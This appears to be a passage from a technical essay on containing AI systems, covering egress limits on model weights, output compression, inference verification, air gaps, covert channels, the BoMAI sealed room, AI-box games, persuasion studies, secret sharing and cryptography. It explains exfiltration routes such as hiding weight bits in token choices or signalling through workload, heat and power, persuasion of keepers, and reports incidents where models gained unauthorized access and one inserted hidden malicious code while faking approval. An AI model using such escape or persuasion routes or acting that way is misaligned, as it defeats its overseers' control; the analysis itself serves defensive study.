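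These limits worked as an alarm rather than a guarantee of the S/R kind. Unusually heavy traffic would reveal a theft, and security systems would block it. The company expected to eventually reach rates low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that it had not reached them yet.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed limits on outgoing data first among ten notable controls and said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The description gives no rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long copying the weights would take. The report treats sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with novel methods as out of scope.

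In April, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Mythos Preview would copy its weights to an outside server and run there on its own. Anthropic rated the security of the weights, together with blocking measures and after-the-fact monitoring, as a weak mitigating factor. It relied more on its judgments that the model probably had no inclination to escape and that an escaped copy could do only limited harm. Neither judgment is a fixed limit, and the second could be wrong for a more capable model.

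Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, still listed egress limits among its ten controls, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so nobody outside the company can tell whether egress limits are among them.

The 2025 report described egress limits as a step towards air-gapped networks. In its published safety roadmap, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to a company update, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon.

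### Fewer bits per answer

Compressing legitimate output lets operators lower R, the limit on outgoing data. A thief gains little from further compression, because weights that are already compressed have hardly any redundancy left to remove.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tried three ways to shrink the data a large model sends. In each, the sender and the receiver both run a small language model that doesn't need to be secret.

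The mildest method compresses the text without losing any words. The small model predicts each next token, and the sender uses fewer bits for tokens with a higher predicted probability. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The receiver can decode the text because its copy of the small model makes the same predictions. This method reduced responses to about 7% of their original size, while gzip, a common compression program, reduces most text to about a third. Adding weights that tuned the small model to a subject made the compressed text about half the size it was with the untuned model.

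The next method does not preserve the exact wording. The large model rewrites its answer as briefly as it can, and the same coding then compresses the result to between 3.4% and 3.9% of the original size.

The most extreme method borrows from the game of Twenty Questions. The small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempts a problem and then asks the large one, Claude Opus 4.5, a yes-or-no question about its approach, such as whether its third step is correct. Opus answers with a single bit and Haiku revises its solution. They repeat this for ten rounds, so only ten bits leave. The questions don't need to be sent, because Haiku's behaviour is predictable once the problem and the settings are fixed, and a copy of Haiku inside can work out what the copy outside will ask.

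The table applies these figures to the service that writes a million tokens a second. It counts a token as four characters, or 32 bits of plain text, and a typical answer as 500 tokens.

| What leaves | Bits per token | Line needed | Least time for squeezed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tokens | 16 | 16 Mbit/s | 17 hours |
| Exact text, compressed | 2.3 | 2.3 Mbit/s | 5 days |
| Short rewrite, compressed | 1.1 | 1.1 Mbit/s | 11 days |
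| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.02 | 20 kbit/s | 19 months |

The ten bits in the last row are usually not enough, though they would transform the problem if they were. On problems that Haiku had got wrong and for which there was a correct Opus answer, the ten bits led Haiku to the right answer in 23% to 72% of cases on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. These figures overstate what Opus contributed, because ten rounds of revision also give Haiku more time to think. Rinberg and colleagues checked this by letting Haiku answer its own questions, so that no bits were sent. Haiku then recovered 28% of the geometry problems, against 37% with Opus's help. On a set of competition mathematics problems it did better alone, with 11% against 7%. Averaged over the eight tests, Opus's ten bits added only about two percentage points.

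Better questions might improve recovery. When Opus also wrote the questions, recovery on programming problems rose from 38% to 52%. This simulated a future small model that could write better questions, since a receiver without Opus could not know what Opus had asked.

Rinberg and colleagues propose sending ten bits first, then a short rewrite if the result is not good enough, and finally the exact text. Most of the data sent comes from the fallbacks. A short rewrite of a 500-token answer takes about 550 bits. If ten bits suffice for 30% of answers and the rest need a rewrite, the average is about 390 bits, so trying ten bits first saves little more than a quarter of the data compared with rewriting every answer. For now, most of the reduction comes from rewriting, which would delay copying the AI out by days.

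### Checking each token against the model

Compressing the model's outputs allows a tighter limit on outgoing data, but a thief who controls the inference server can still use all the remaining capacity to send out stolen weights hidden in ordinary text, a technique called steganography. Where two words would serve equally well, the choice between them can encode one bit, which an accomplice posing as a customer can then decode. Filters that look for strange text miss this because the text reads normally.

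Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed removing that freedom. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the program uses a random number to choose among them. Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.6, "a" has 0.3 and "one" has 0.1. The program lays these end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number, say 0.72, and picks the token in whose stretch it falls, here "a". The number comes from a seed, a starting value that fixes the whole sequence of draws. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore get the same token, and would have evidence of tampering if a thief sent "the" instead.

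The check runs on a separate, trusted server, which processes the finished reply in one pass. This is three to ten times faster than writing the reply again token by token.

The server can't require an exact match between machines, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The boundary between "the" and "a" might lie at 0.6000 on one machine and 0.6001 on another, so a random draw between those values gives different tokens even though nobody has cheated. The server therefore scores how plausible each token is, given that amount of noise, and flags the implausible ones. A careful thief can still hide bits in the choice of token when a draw lands very close to a boundary, but such draws are rare.

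Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, the thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity without detection, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. With the same slowdown, the theft in the earlier example would take about 145 days instead of 17 hours.

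The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10<sup>-2</sup>, or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10<sup>-2</sup>%, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to each token, a service that writes a million tokens a second would face up to 10,000 false alarms a second at the higher rate, or 100 at the lower. Even 100 a second is too many for people to investigate one by one, so the provider would have to look for patterns across many flags.

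This guarantee is of a weaker kind than the S/R bound, because the paper's proofs of how much a thief can hide assume that the checking server is honest and the noise estimates are right. The server also needs its own copy of the weights, which must also be protected. If the check fails, R alone still limits the theft, so it makes sense to use both, but their benefits don't multiply. While the check holds, the thief gets about 80 kbit/s out of the example service whether or not compression has narrowed the line.

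Verification confirms only that the output is what the model would have produced, so, as Rinberg and colleagues note, it offers no defence if the model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. This weakness matters more for a rogue AI than for a human thief. An AI that gained access to its weights file and wrote the contents into its replies would pass, because rerunning the model would produce the same replies. The operators would have to keep that file out of the AI's reach and rely on the cap on outgoing data.

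The method has moved beyond small models. In its October 2026 roadmap update, Anthropic said it had built a prototype that runs on production traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began to cryptographically sign all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one extremely rare, harmless fault.

### What fits through a narrow line

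A person can carry the weights out on a drive. One two-terabyte drive leaving the building each day moves as much data as a 185 Mbit/s line, more than ten times what the example service needs. Against this, the draft SL5 standard calls for guards, double-door entrances, shielded racks, a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone, and encryption for drives that have to travel. These protections depend on engineering or on people, and a fixed limit on the cable doesn't strengthen them.

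An egress limit does little to protect small models. A model with three billion parameters at four bits each crosses a 16 Mbit/s line in under 13 minutes. The limit also does little to protect a small secret improvement to a model that anyone can download, because S counts only the data the receiver lacks. A 100-megabyte improvement takes about 13 minutes to send even at 1 Mbit/s.

A rival may not need the weights, because it can train its own model on the AI's outputs to pick up some of the same skills, which is called distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it uses roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copying model improves markedly at high-risk tasks such as cyberattacks. At 2,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts would pass through the example service's line in 20 seconds. To make distillation harder, Anthropic hides or paraphrases much of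 what its newest public model writes between steps of a task, but it describes these defences as "not yet highly robust". Distillation produces a different and usually weaker system, so an AI trying to survive would gain less from it than a competitor would.

Harmful content is even smaller. A ten-kilobyte program that breaks into other computers takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 1 Mbit/s. The ten-bit protocol would limit such content better than any realistic cap on a chat service, since ten yes-or-no answers can steer the small model to at most 1,024 different replies, but the bits add up over many conversations.

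An AI can also act on the outside world without its weights being copied out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave models internet access on purpose. ai.rud.is reports that ten of 122 runs led to unsanctioned actions against real targets. In the most serious, which involved only ordinary text and a little code, a model offered a public software project a useful repair with malicious code hidden inside it, then used a second account to make the change look approved.

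A copy of an AI can also be dangerous without leaving the company's machines. In its April 2026 assessment, Anthropic considered an AI that starts an unmonitored instance of itself on those machines, where the weights already are. Such a copy would still need a connection to the outside world, but a slow one could be enough. A line limited to 100 bits a second would take 320 years to send the compressed weights, but it can carry about twelve characters a second, which is faster than most people type and enough to operate a computer elsewhere by typed commands.

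## Can an AI be sealed off from the world and from the people around it?

Even a connection of 100 bits a second could let an AI operate a remote computer, so stricter containment would remove the connection entirely. Physical isolation has several layers, each of which blocks a different medium that can carry signals.

### Air gaps, shielding, one-way links and power

An air gap removes every network connection, including cables, which are by far the best carriers of signals. Sound, radio waves and heat can still carry signals through air, walls and pipes. Attackers and researchers have repeatedly crossed air gaps. Babcock and colleagues add that disconnecting an AI from the internet does not stop it from falsifying its own tests, disabling its monitoring systems or altering its hardware.

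A shielded room, or Faraday cage, has walls of continuous metal. A radio wave that reaches the metal drives electric currents in it, and the currents produce a field that opposes the wave. The wave's strength falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for each "skin depth" of metal it crosses. The skin depth is

δ = √(ρ/(πfμ)),

where ρ is the metal's resistivity, μ its magnetic permeability and f the wave's frequency. In copper at a million hertz it is 0.065 millimetres, so a sheet one millimetre thick weakens the wave more than four million times. At 50 hertz the skin depth is nine millimetres, and absorption in the same sheet removes only about a tenth of the field's strength. Slow signals carry little data, but by Shannon's formula a band 50 hertz wide, with a signal only as strong as the noise, still carries 50 bits a second, or about six characters. The formula for skin depth follows from the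 laws of electromagnetism. How well a particular room works also depends on the joints around its door, vents and cables, which are a matter of engineering.

A one-way data link lets the keepers send material in without giving the AI a way to reply. It can be an optical fibre with a light source at the outer end and only a detector at the AI's end. The glass carries light equally well both ways, but a signal needs energy, and the AI's end has no light source to supply it. Some semiconductor detectors emit faint flashes as they register light, so inspectors would have to check the detector as well.

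Power cables can leak information because a chip draws more current when it works harder. Anyone who can measure the supply can follow the AI's workload, and the AI could vary its workload to send a message. A generator inside the shield would remove the need for a cable, but heat would still have to leave the room. Energy is conserved, so a computer that runs steadily on 100 kilowatts gives off 100 kilowatts of heat. If the cooling water takes ten minutes to settle after a change in workload, and an outside observer can distinguish only two temperatures, the AI could send six bits an hour. The keepers could spoil the signal with an electric heater that makes up the difference whenever the chips slow down.

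### Why nobody can list every leak

The heater is one answer to a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The program's owner would like to see the data. The confinement problem is how to run the program so that it cannot pass anything to anyone except the customer.

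Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could save the data in a file that its owner can read, or hide a few bits in the bill for its use, since the owner has to receive a copy. A subtler leak uses file locks. Many systems refuse to open a file for one program while another is using it, so the confined program can hold a file open to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, without writing any data to it. A cooperating program on the same machine reads the signal by repeatedly trying to open the file. With two more files to show when each bit is ready and when it has been read, the two programs can exchange messages of any length.

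The last leak on the list is the program's effect on the speed of the machine. The program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, and a second program can notice the changes in performance. Lampson called paths like this one covert channels. Noise slows them down but doesn't close them, because coding can make a message reliable however faint the effect is. If the program sends one bit every ten seconds and the observer misreads 40% of them, each attempt still carries

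1 + 0.4 log<sub>2</sub> 0.4 + 0.6 log<sub>2</sub> 0.6 ≈ 0.029

reliable bits. That is one bit every six minutes or so, and about 250 a day.

Forbidding a program to call on any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical", since even sharing a processor or reading a disk involves the operating system. The defender therefore has to trust the operating system, and to list and block every channel that runs through it. A channel is any effect of the program that an outsider can observe. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A design document covers only the effects its writers had in mind. The rules of a file system, for example, specify who may read a file but usually not how long a refusal takes.

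Lampson's remedy was masking, in which the customer decides in advance what goes into each channel. The operating system then enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk accesses. Because masking can use a lot of computing resources, Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative, which was to limit how many bits a covert channel can carry.

A limit on leaked bits protects less when the sender knows which bit matters most. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, considers a program and an owner that can each reason about what the other expects. If both can work out that the most damaging fact about a customer is whether she has a certain diagnosis, one bit is enough to reveal it. The limit then limits the harm only if it leaves too little capacity to send even that fact.

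Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary limits still work where the harm is spread over many bits. Copying an AI's weights is one such case, so the argument doesn't shorten the time needed to copy them. The argument does apply to an AI with an accomplice outside, such as another copy of itself waiting for a signal to act.

### The 131-B2 mixer

The American armed forces discovered during the Second World War how easily a channel can go unnoticed. They encrypted teleprinter messages with the 131-B2, a mixing machine from Bell Telephone. According to the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology, this was a one-time tape system, which combined each five-bit character with five random bits from a punched tape. Such a system is a form of the one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computing can break.

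*TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), confirms that an encryption machine leaked its messages. In 1943, while Bell was testing one of these machines, a researcher noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the machine advanced. He could read the message that the machine was enciphering from the spikes.

The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could recover text from the spikes outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road and about 80 feet from a Signal Corps code room, and captured about an hour of its signals. Within about four hours they had recovered roughly three quarters of the text. The cipher was mathematically sound, but it guarantees only that the enciphered message reveals nothing, and the spikes came from electrical parts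 handling the original message.

Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering its cables and masking its signals with others. It built a modified mixer with shielding and filters, which meant enclosing the machine almost completely. The Signal Corps rejected this version because it had trouble getting rid of heat, was hard to maintain and left operators little access to the controls. Commanders instead received a warning and advice to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their code rooms. This zone was too small, since it extended about 50 feet from its centre and Bell had read the messages from 80 feet away.

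After the war the problem was largely forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same model of mixer about a quarter of a mile down its signal line. Engineers began to examine other cipher machines, and everything they tested radiated. In machines with rotors, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors moving. Microphones in the room could pick up enough sound to recover text, and soundproofing tiles made this easier by removing echoes. Engineers tried to fix a teleprinter by making all its relays operate together, so that each character produced one spike instead of five. But the size of the spike still depended on the character, and analysts could read the text quickly. According to *TEMPEST*, people found new channels faster than they suppressed the old ones. The NSA has blacked out the text under a later heading, "Seismics".

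The 131-B2's relays acted as radios without anyone intending it, and Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that an AI could make non-radio components do so on purpose. To leak a message, an AI that controls its own workload could choose computations that make its hardware radiate more strongly, and could encode the message so that it can be recovered despite the noise.

### A sealed room with the operator inside

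Shields and filters take away an AI's means of reaching the outside world. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a sealed room that would also remove the AI's incentive to reach it. They call the system BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence.

BoMAI learns by reinforcement. It puts a short text on a screen, a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1, and over time it learns to choose texts that earn more. The operator sits with it in a sealed room that has one door. Work proceeds in episodes of m steps, numbered from 0 to m − 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0. At step j, BoMAI tries to maximize only the expected value of

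r<sub>j</sub> + r<sub>j+1</sub> + … + r<sub>m−1</sub>,

the rewards still to come in the current episode.

An ordinary reward-maximizing AI could gain by taking over the world, because it could then give itself the highest reward for as long as it ran. BoMAI would gain nothing, because any plan that involves the outside world has to wait until the operator leaves, and by then every reward it is trying to maximize is final.

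Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that a large company could afford. The operator works inside a glass box surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete shell with a Faraday cage. The operator types by blocking laser beams and cannot reach the computer's hardware. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the whole structure, with the operator inside. They consider the operator's job much less dangerous than coal mining.

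Lampson tried to list leaks one by one. Cohen and colleagues instead list the physical carriers of information, and find only four: waves in matter, packets of matter, light and gravitational waves. Vibration is the hardest to stop, because something solid has to hold the glass box up. They would damp the vibrations in the support and mask what remains with random noise. They even consider neutrinos, which pass through almost everything. A sensitive enough detector outside could in theory reveal where the operator was standing from the neutrinos their body blocked, but a human body blocks only about one every few years. Listing carriers is a better way to search for leaks, because there are far fewer of them than there are software tricks. The list still depends on current physics, and a working room would also have to bring in power for the computer and carry away its heat.

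BoMAI loses its incentive to act on the outside world only if it believes that such actions cannot raise its reward. It has to learn a model of the world from experience, and if nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, two models can fit that experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator types, while in the other it is the number in the computer's memory. With the second model, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting something that would later alter the memory.

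To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues give each model a starting weight proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where β lies between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the memory the model needs to simulate one episode. They assume that an accurate model needs more memory if it also tracks how the AI's actions affect the outside world during the episode and how those effects feed back into the reward. A small β therefore gives such a model a much lower starting weight. On that assumption, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually and permanently settles on harmless models approaches 1.

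The proof doesn't cover what BoMAI might do before it settles. For that period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn very early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The proof also concerns an algorithm that no computer could run, because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds. Their evidence for the assumption about memory is a small survey of learning programs, which used more memory in larger environments.

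Even if all of this works, BoMAI still gains from manipulating the person who types the rewards. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the design, a reader gave the example of an operator who asks whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI would answer no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards. The author conceded that the design suits only tasks the operator can judge without leaving. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that BoMAI would produce answers that look good to a human instead of answers that are good.

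Cohen and colleagues don't regard this kind of deception as dangerous, because the operators can keep adjusting the setup until the answers improve. That seems too relaxed, because a convincing but faulty drug design does its damage after the operator has carried it out of the room, even if the AI gains nothing from it.

The room therefore removes the incentive to seek power outside only if the AI maximizes reward within one episode. Both the room and the short horizon are necessary. A short-sighted AI with an internet connection could still try to seize control of its reward before the episode ended. If an AI's goals extended beyond the episode, the room would confine it without removing that incentive, and the operator would leave each session with whatever message it had composed. In the discussion, the author accepted that a practical approximation of BoMAI would need checking for subsystems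 with goals of their own.

### Can an AI talk its way out?

Yudkowsky set up the AI-box games to test this weakness. In the first two, in March and July 2002, he played the AI over a private text chat for at least two hours. He promised the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that the games may have helped convince the early AI safety community that containment was a dead end.

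Two games are very little evidence for such a large conclusion, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal". Both sides keep the conversation secret, so nobody else can judge whether the same argument would work again. Yudkowsky chose gatekeepers who already favoured boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded.

The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game also favour the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, may not consult real friends and has sole power to release the AI. If he asks for a week to think or a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the week has passed or that the cure has been supplied. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI player lost and the gatekeeper found uninteresting. A commenter there said he would respond to a real AI's proposal by sleeping on it and asking other smart people,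 which the game forbids. However, the AI player is only human, so the games could also understate the danger. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but said he did not have time to run them.

Controlled experiments now give better evidence, though about a different task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI arguing for it, and then rated it again. The table gives the change in agreement, in percentage points, relative to people who chatted about a neutral topic.

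| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a children's charity as professional canvassers did.

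Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI began almost at once and wrote 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 51 words every 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. That rate is about 27 bits a second in plain text, which keepers could enforce with a slow transmitter. A limit on outgoing data could therefore also make the AI less persuasive. Some persuasive ability would remain, because the slowed AI still matched some of the best human debaters in the world, and a more capable one might persuade more with each word.

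An earlier experiment, from August 2025, compared chatbots with short videos of human advocates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model was more persuasive than the video on immigration. This is weaker evidence about persuasive skill, since a chatbot, unlike a video, can respond to a person's doubts. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 76,977 people and 19 models in which prompting and further training after the main run raised persuasiveness far more than model size did. Keepers therefore can't assume that a small model is a poor persuader.

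No participant in these experiments was asked to break a rule. Persuading a trained guard to open a door, with colleagues watching and a career at stake, is much harder than shifting someone's opinion of a policy by about 13 points. But the experiments lasted minutes and involved strangers, while a guard might talk to the same AI every day for years.

### Making persuasion need several people

Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect that an AI trying to persuade people might fail and would risk being detected. They recommend making persuasion harder still with multi-party authorization, which requires several people to approve an action, and secret sharing, which splits a key among several people.

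A crude way to divide a key is to give each person some of its digits, as with the two guards who each hold half the digits for the steel door. An intruder who wins over one guard has only 10<sup>10</sup> possibilities to try instead of 10<sup>20</sup>. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, avoids this weakness. Any k of n people can reconstruct the secret together, but fewer than k people learn nothing about it.

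Shamir's method uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and so on. To require three people, the dealer picks a prime number p larger than the secret s, and two random numbers a and b below p. The dealer then computes

f(x) = s + ax + bx<sup>2</sup>,

keeping only the remainder after division by p. The first person receives f(1), the second f(2) and the third f(3). Together they can recover the secret, because

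s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3),

again keeping only the remainder.

For example, if p = 11, s = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the shares are 4, 0 and 6. The formula gives 12 − 0 + 6 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, and 7 is the secret. If an AI persuades the first two people to reveal their shares, it knows that s equals 12 + f(3), up to a multiple of 11. Each of the eleven possible values of f(3) gives a different secret, and because the dealer chose a and b at random, the two shares don't make any secret more likely than it was before. A real system would use a far larger prime. This result is a theorem, so it holds however much computing power the AI has.

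The theorem covers only actions that need the secret. It could protect an encrypted copy of the weights, or a command that opens an outgoing line. But if one technician can plug in a cable by hand, the AI needs to persuade only that technician. The machine that combines the shares also briefly holds the whole secret, and its security depends on engineering, not on the theorem.

How much safer three keepers are than one depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each would yield to the AI with a probability of 0.1. If their decisions are independent, all three yield with a probability of

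0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI has found one argument that works on everyone, and that otherwise the keepers decide independently as before. The probability becomes

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

about fifty times higher. Adding more keepers hardly helps. With ten, the first calculation gives one in ten billion and the second still gives 5%.

Nobody knows how likely a universal argument is, but the persuasion experiments give some reason to worry about shared weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by demographic, political and psychological traits, and the AI beat the human persuaders by a statistically significant margin in 45 of 49 groups. Choosing keepers with different backgrounds may therefore protect less than it seems to. Giving them different information would probably help more. For instance, one keeper could decide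 only on evidence from instruments and never read the AI's messages.

Practical adjustments also weaken the protection. Keepers can fall ill or lose their shares, so an organization might prefer a scheme where any three of five keepers are enough. If each yields independently with a probability of 0.1, the chance that at least three do is about 0.0086, almost nine times the chance that all three yield in a three-keeper scheme.

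Detection greatly reduces the risk from repeated attempts. An AI that could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would succeed about 10% of the time. But if each keeper who refuses has a 90% chance of reporting the attempt, and the first report ends all further attempts, then at least one keeper reports more than 99% of first attempts, and the AI's total chance of success stays at about 0.1%. Reporting does not help against a universal argument, because no keeper refuses and so none reports it.

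### How much can a sealed AI tell anyone?

Chalmers's objection that a system with no output is pointless applies even if the containment is perfect and the keepers can't be corrupted. He also argued that a leakproof system would have to keep out information about people, since a far more intelligent system could learn from human writing how to persuade its keepers. Today's language models don't meet that condition, because their developers train them on vast amounts of human text.

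This argument correctly rules out a perfect seal. Schroeder de Witt reaches the same conclusion for covert channels: keepers can reduce their capacity, but not to zero while the system remains useful. But the argument doesn't show that every imperfect seal is equally bad. Chalmers himself thought confinement was more likely to work on early systems than on a superintelligence.

Keepers can control how much freedom the AI has in choosing its output. If they accept only a yes or a no, they can decide beforehand how to respond to each. Twenty such answers make about a million possible sequences, too many to plan for one by one. A page of 3,000 characters, at roughly one bit of information per character of English, could be any of about 10<sup>900</sup> different pages. One of these might persuade a particular keeper to release the AI, and the keepers have no way to search for it in advance.

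An AI limited to one-bit answers, such as yes or no, has almost no room to persuade anyone, but its answers can still be false. If its operators ask whether a new drug is safe, they have to trust the answer or test the drug themselves. Testing removes much of the benefit of asking, unless checking an answer takes far less work than finding it.

The people who work with a strictly sealed AI can also break the seal. Babcock and colleagues warn that a container can be usable only up to a point, after which a researcher breaks something critical to security to keep working. The Signal Corps faced a similar choice between security and ease of use when it turned down Bell's enclosed mixer, and the original 131-B2 was still leaking messages in 1951.

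## What can cryptography guarantee against an arbitrarily capable attacker?

Cryptography can protect information where shields and locked rooms cannot. Encrypted weights may travel between sites on a drive, for example, and the command that opens an outgoing line may cross a network that the AI controls. A few ciphers can be proved, in a few lines, to be secure against an attacker with unlimited intelligence and computing power. But almost all ciphers in daily use, including those that protect banks and websites, are secure only until someone finds a fast way to solve a particular mathematical problem.

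### Perfect secrecy and its price

The best-known cipher of the first kind is the one-time pad. The message m is a string of n bits, and the sender and receiver share a key k, another string of n bits that they produced by tossing a fair coin n times. The sender transmits the ciphertext

c = m ⊕ k,

where ⊕ compares two strings position by position and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The receiver computes c ⊕ k. Combining a string with the same key twice restores it, so the result is m.

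To see what an eavesdropper learns, take any message m and any ciphertext c. Exactly one key turns m into c, namely m ⊕ c, and the coin produces that key with probability 2<sup>-n</sup>. Therefore

P(c | m) = 2<sup>-n</sup>

for every message. Since this doesn't depend on m, the overall probability P(c) is also 2<sup>-n</sup>. Bayes' rule then gives

P(m | c) = P(c | m) P(m) / P(c) = P(m).

Perfect secrecy means that each message is exactly as likely after an eavesdropper sees the ciphertext as it was before. The proof makes no assumptions about the eavesdropper's methods, so it covers ones nobody has thought of yet.

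Suppose we number the letters A to Z from 0 to 25 and encrypt a message by adding a separate random number from 0 to 25 to each letter, starting again from A after Z. With the key 5, 22, 11, 9, the word STAY becomes XPLH. An attacker who tries every key will find STAY, but will also find FLEE (with the key 18, 4, 7, 3) and every other four-letter combination, and the ciphertext gives no evidence for one over another.

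Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that any cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If there were fewer keys, an attacker with unlimited computing power could decrypt the ciphertext with each of them, and the resulting list would be too short to include every possible message. She could rule out the missing ones, so the ciphertext would have revealed something about the message.

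A two-terabyte drive full of random bits protects about six months of traffic on a 1 Mbit/s line. Someone first has to carry a copy to the other end, and both copies must stay secret. The users also have to destroy each part of the pad after use. If they encrypt two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts:

c<sub>1</sub> ⊕ c<sub>2</sub> = m<sub>1</sub> ⊕ m<sub>2</sub>.

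If two messages are encrypted with the same one-time pad key, an attacker can combine the ciphertexts to cancel out the key, and the patterns of ordinary language are often enough to separate the two messages. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had issued some pad pages twice.

The key must also be truly random. A program can stretch a short random seed into a long key that looks random, but the proof no longer applies because an attacker has to search only the possible seeds.

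Perfect secrecy doesn't prevent tampering. An attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message without needing to read it. A second one-time method detects this. The sender and receiver share two random numbers a and b, both below a large prime p, and the sender attaches the tag

t = am + b,

keeping only the remainder after division by p. Here m is the message written as a number below p. Someone who sees m and t still faces p equally likely pairs of a and b. For any different message, each possible tag fits exactly one of those pairs, so a forger succeeds with probability 1/p. With a 128-bit prime, that is about one in 10<sup>38</sup>. An AI that controlled the cable could block a command protected this way but would almost certainly fail to forge one.

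### Why most ciphers rest on a conjecture

A shopper and a website can't use a one-time pad if they don't already share a secret key. Public-key cryptography solves that problem by letting the website publish one key for encrypting messages and keep another private for decrypting them. In the RSA system, the public key includes the product N of two large secret primes. Anyone who factors N can work out the private key.

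A public key determines its private key, so an attacker with unlimited computing power can always find the private key. Public-key encryption can therefore never offer perfect secrecy, and its protection depends on how much computation an attack requires.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes how cryptographers define security and try to prove it. They call a system secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible advantage. They try to prove this by reduction, showing that anyone who could break the system efficiently could also solve some well-studied problem efficiently. The reduction is a theorem, but the claim that nobody can solve the problem efficiently is only a hardness assumption.

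Proving that even one public-key cipher resists every efficient attacker would be extremely difficult, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. A computer can quickly check a guess at a private key, so if P equalled NP, it could also find the key quickly. The same is true of a cipher such as AES, the standard way to encrypt bulk data with a short shared key. The enormous energy needed to try every key protects users only from attackers who have no shortcut.

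### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater use both kinds of cipher in an example where Alice and Bob try to stop an AI called AIvan from reading Alice's message to Bob. AIvan's assumed powers grow over the course of the example, from discovering stored keys to inventing new physics.

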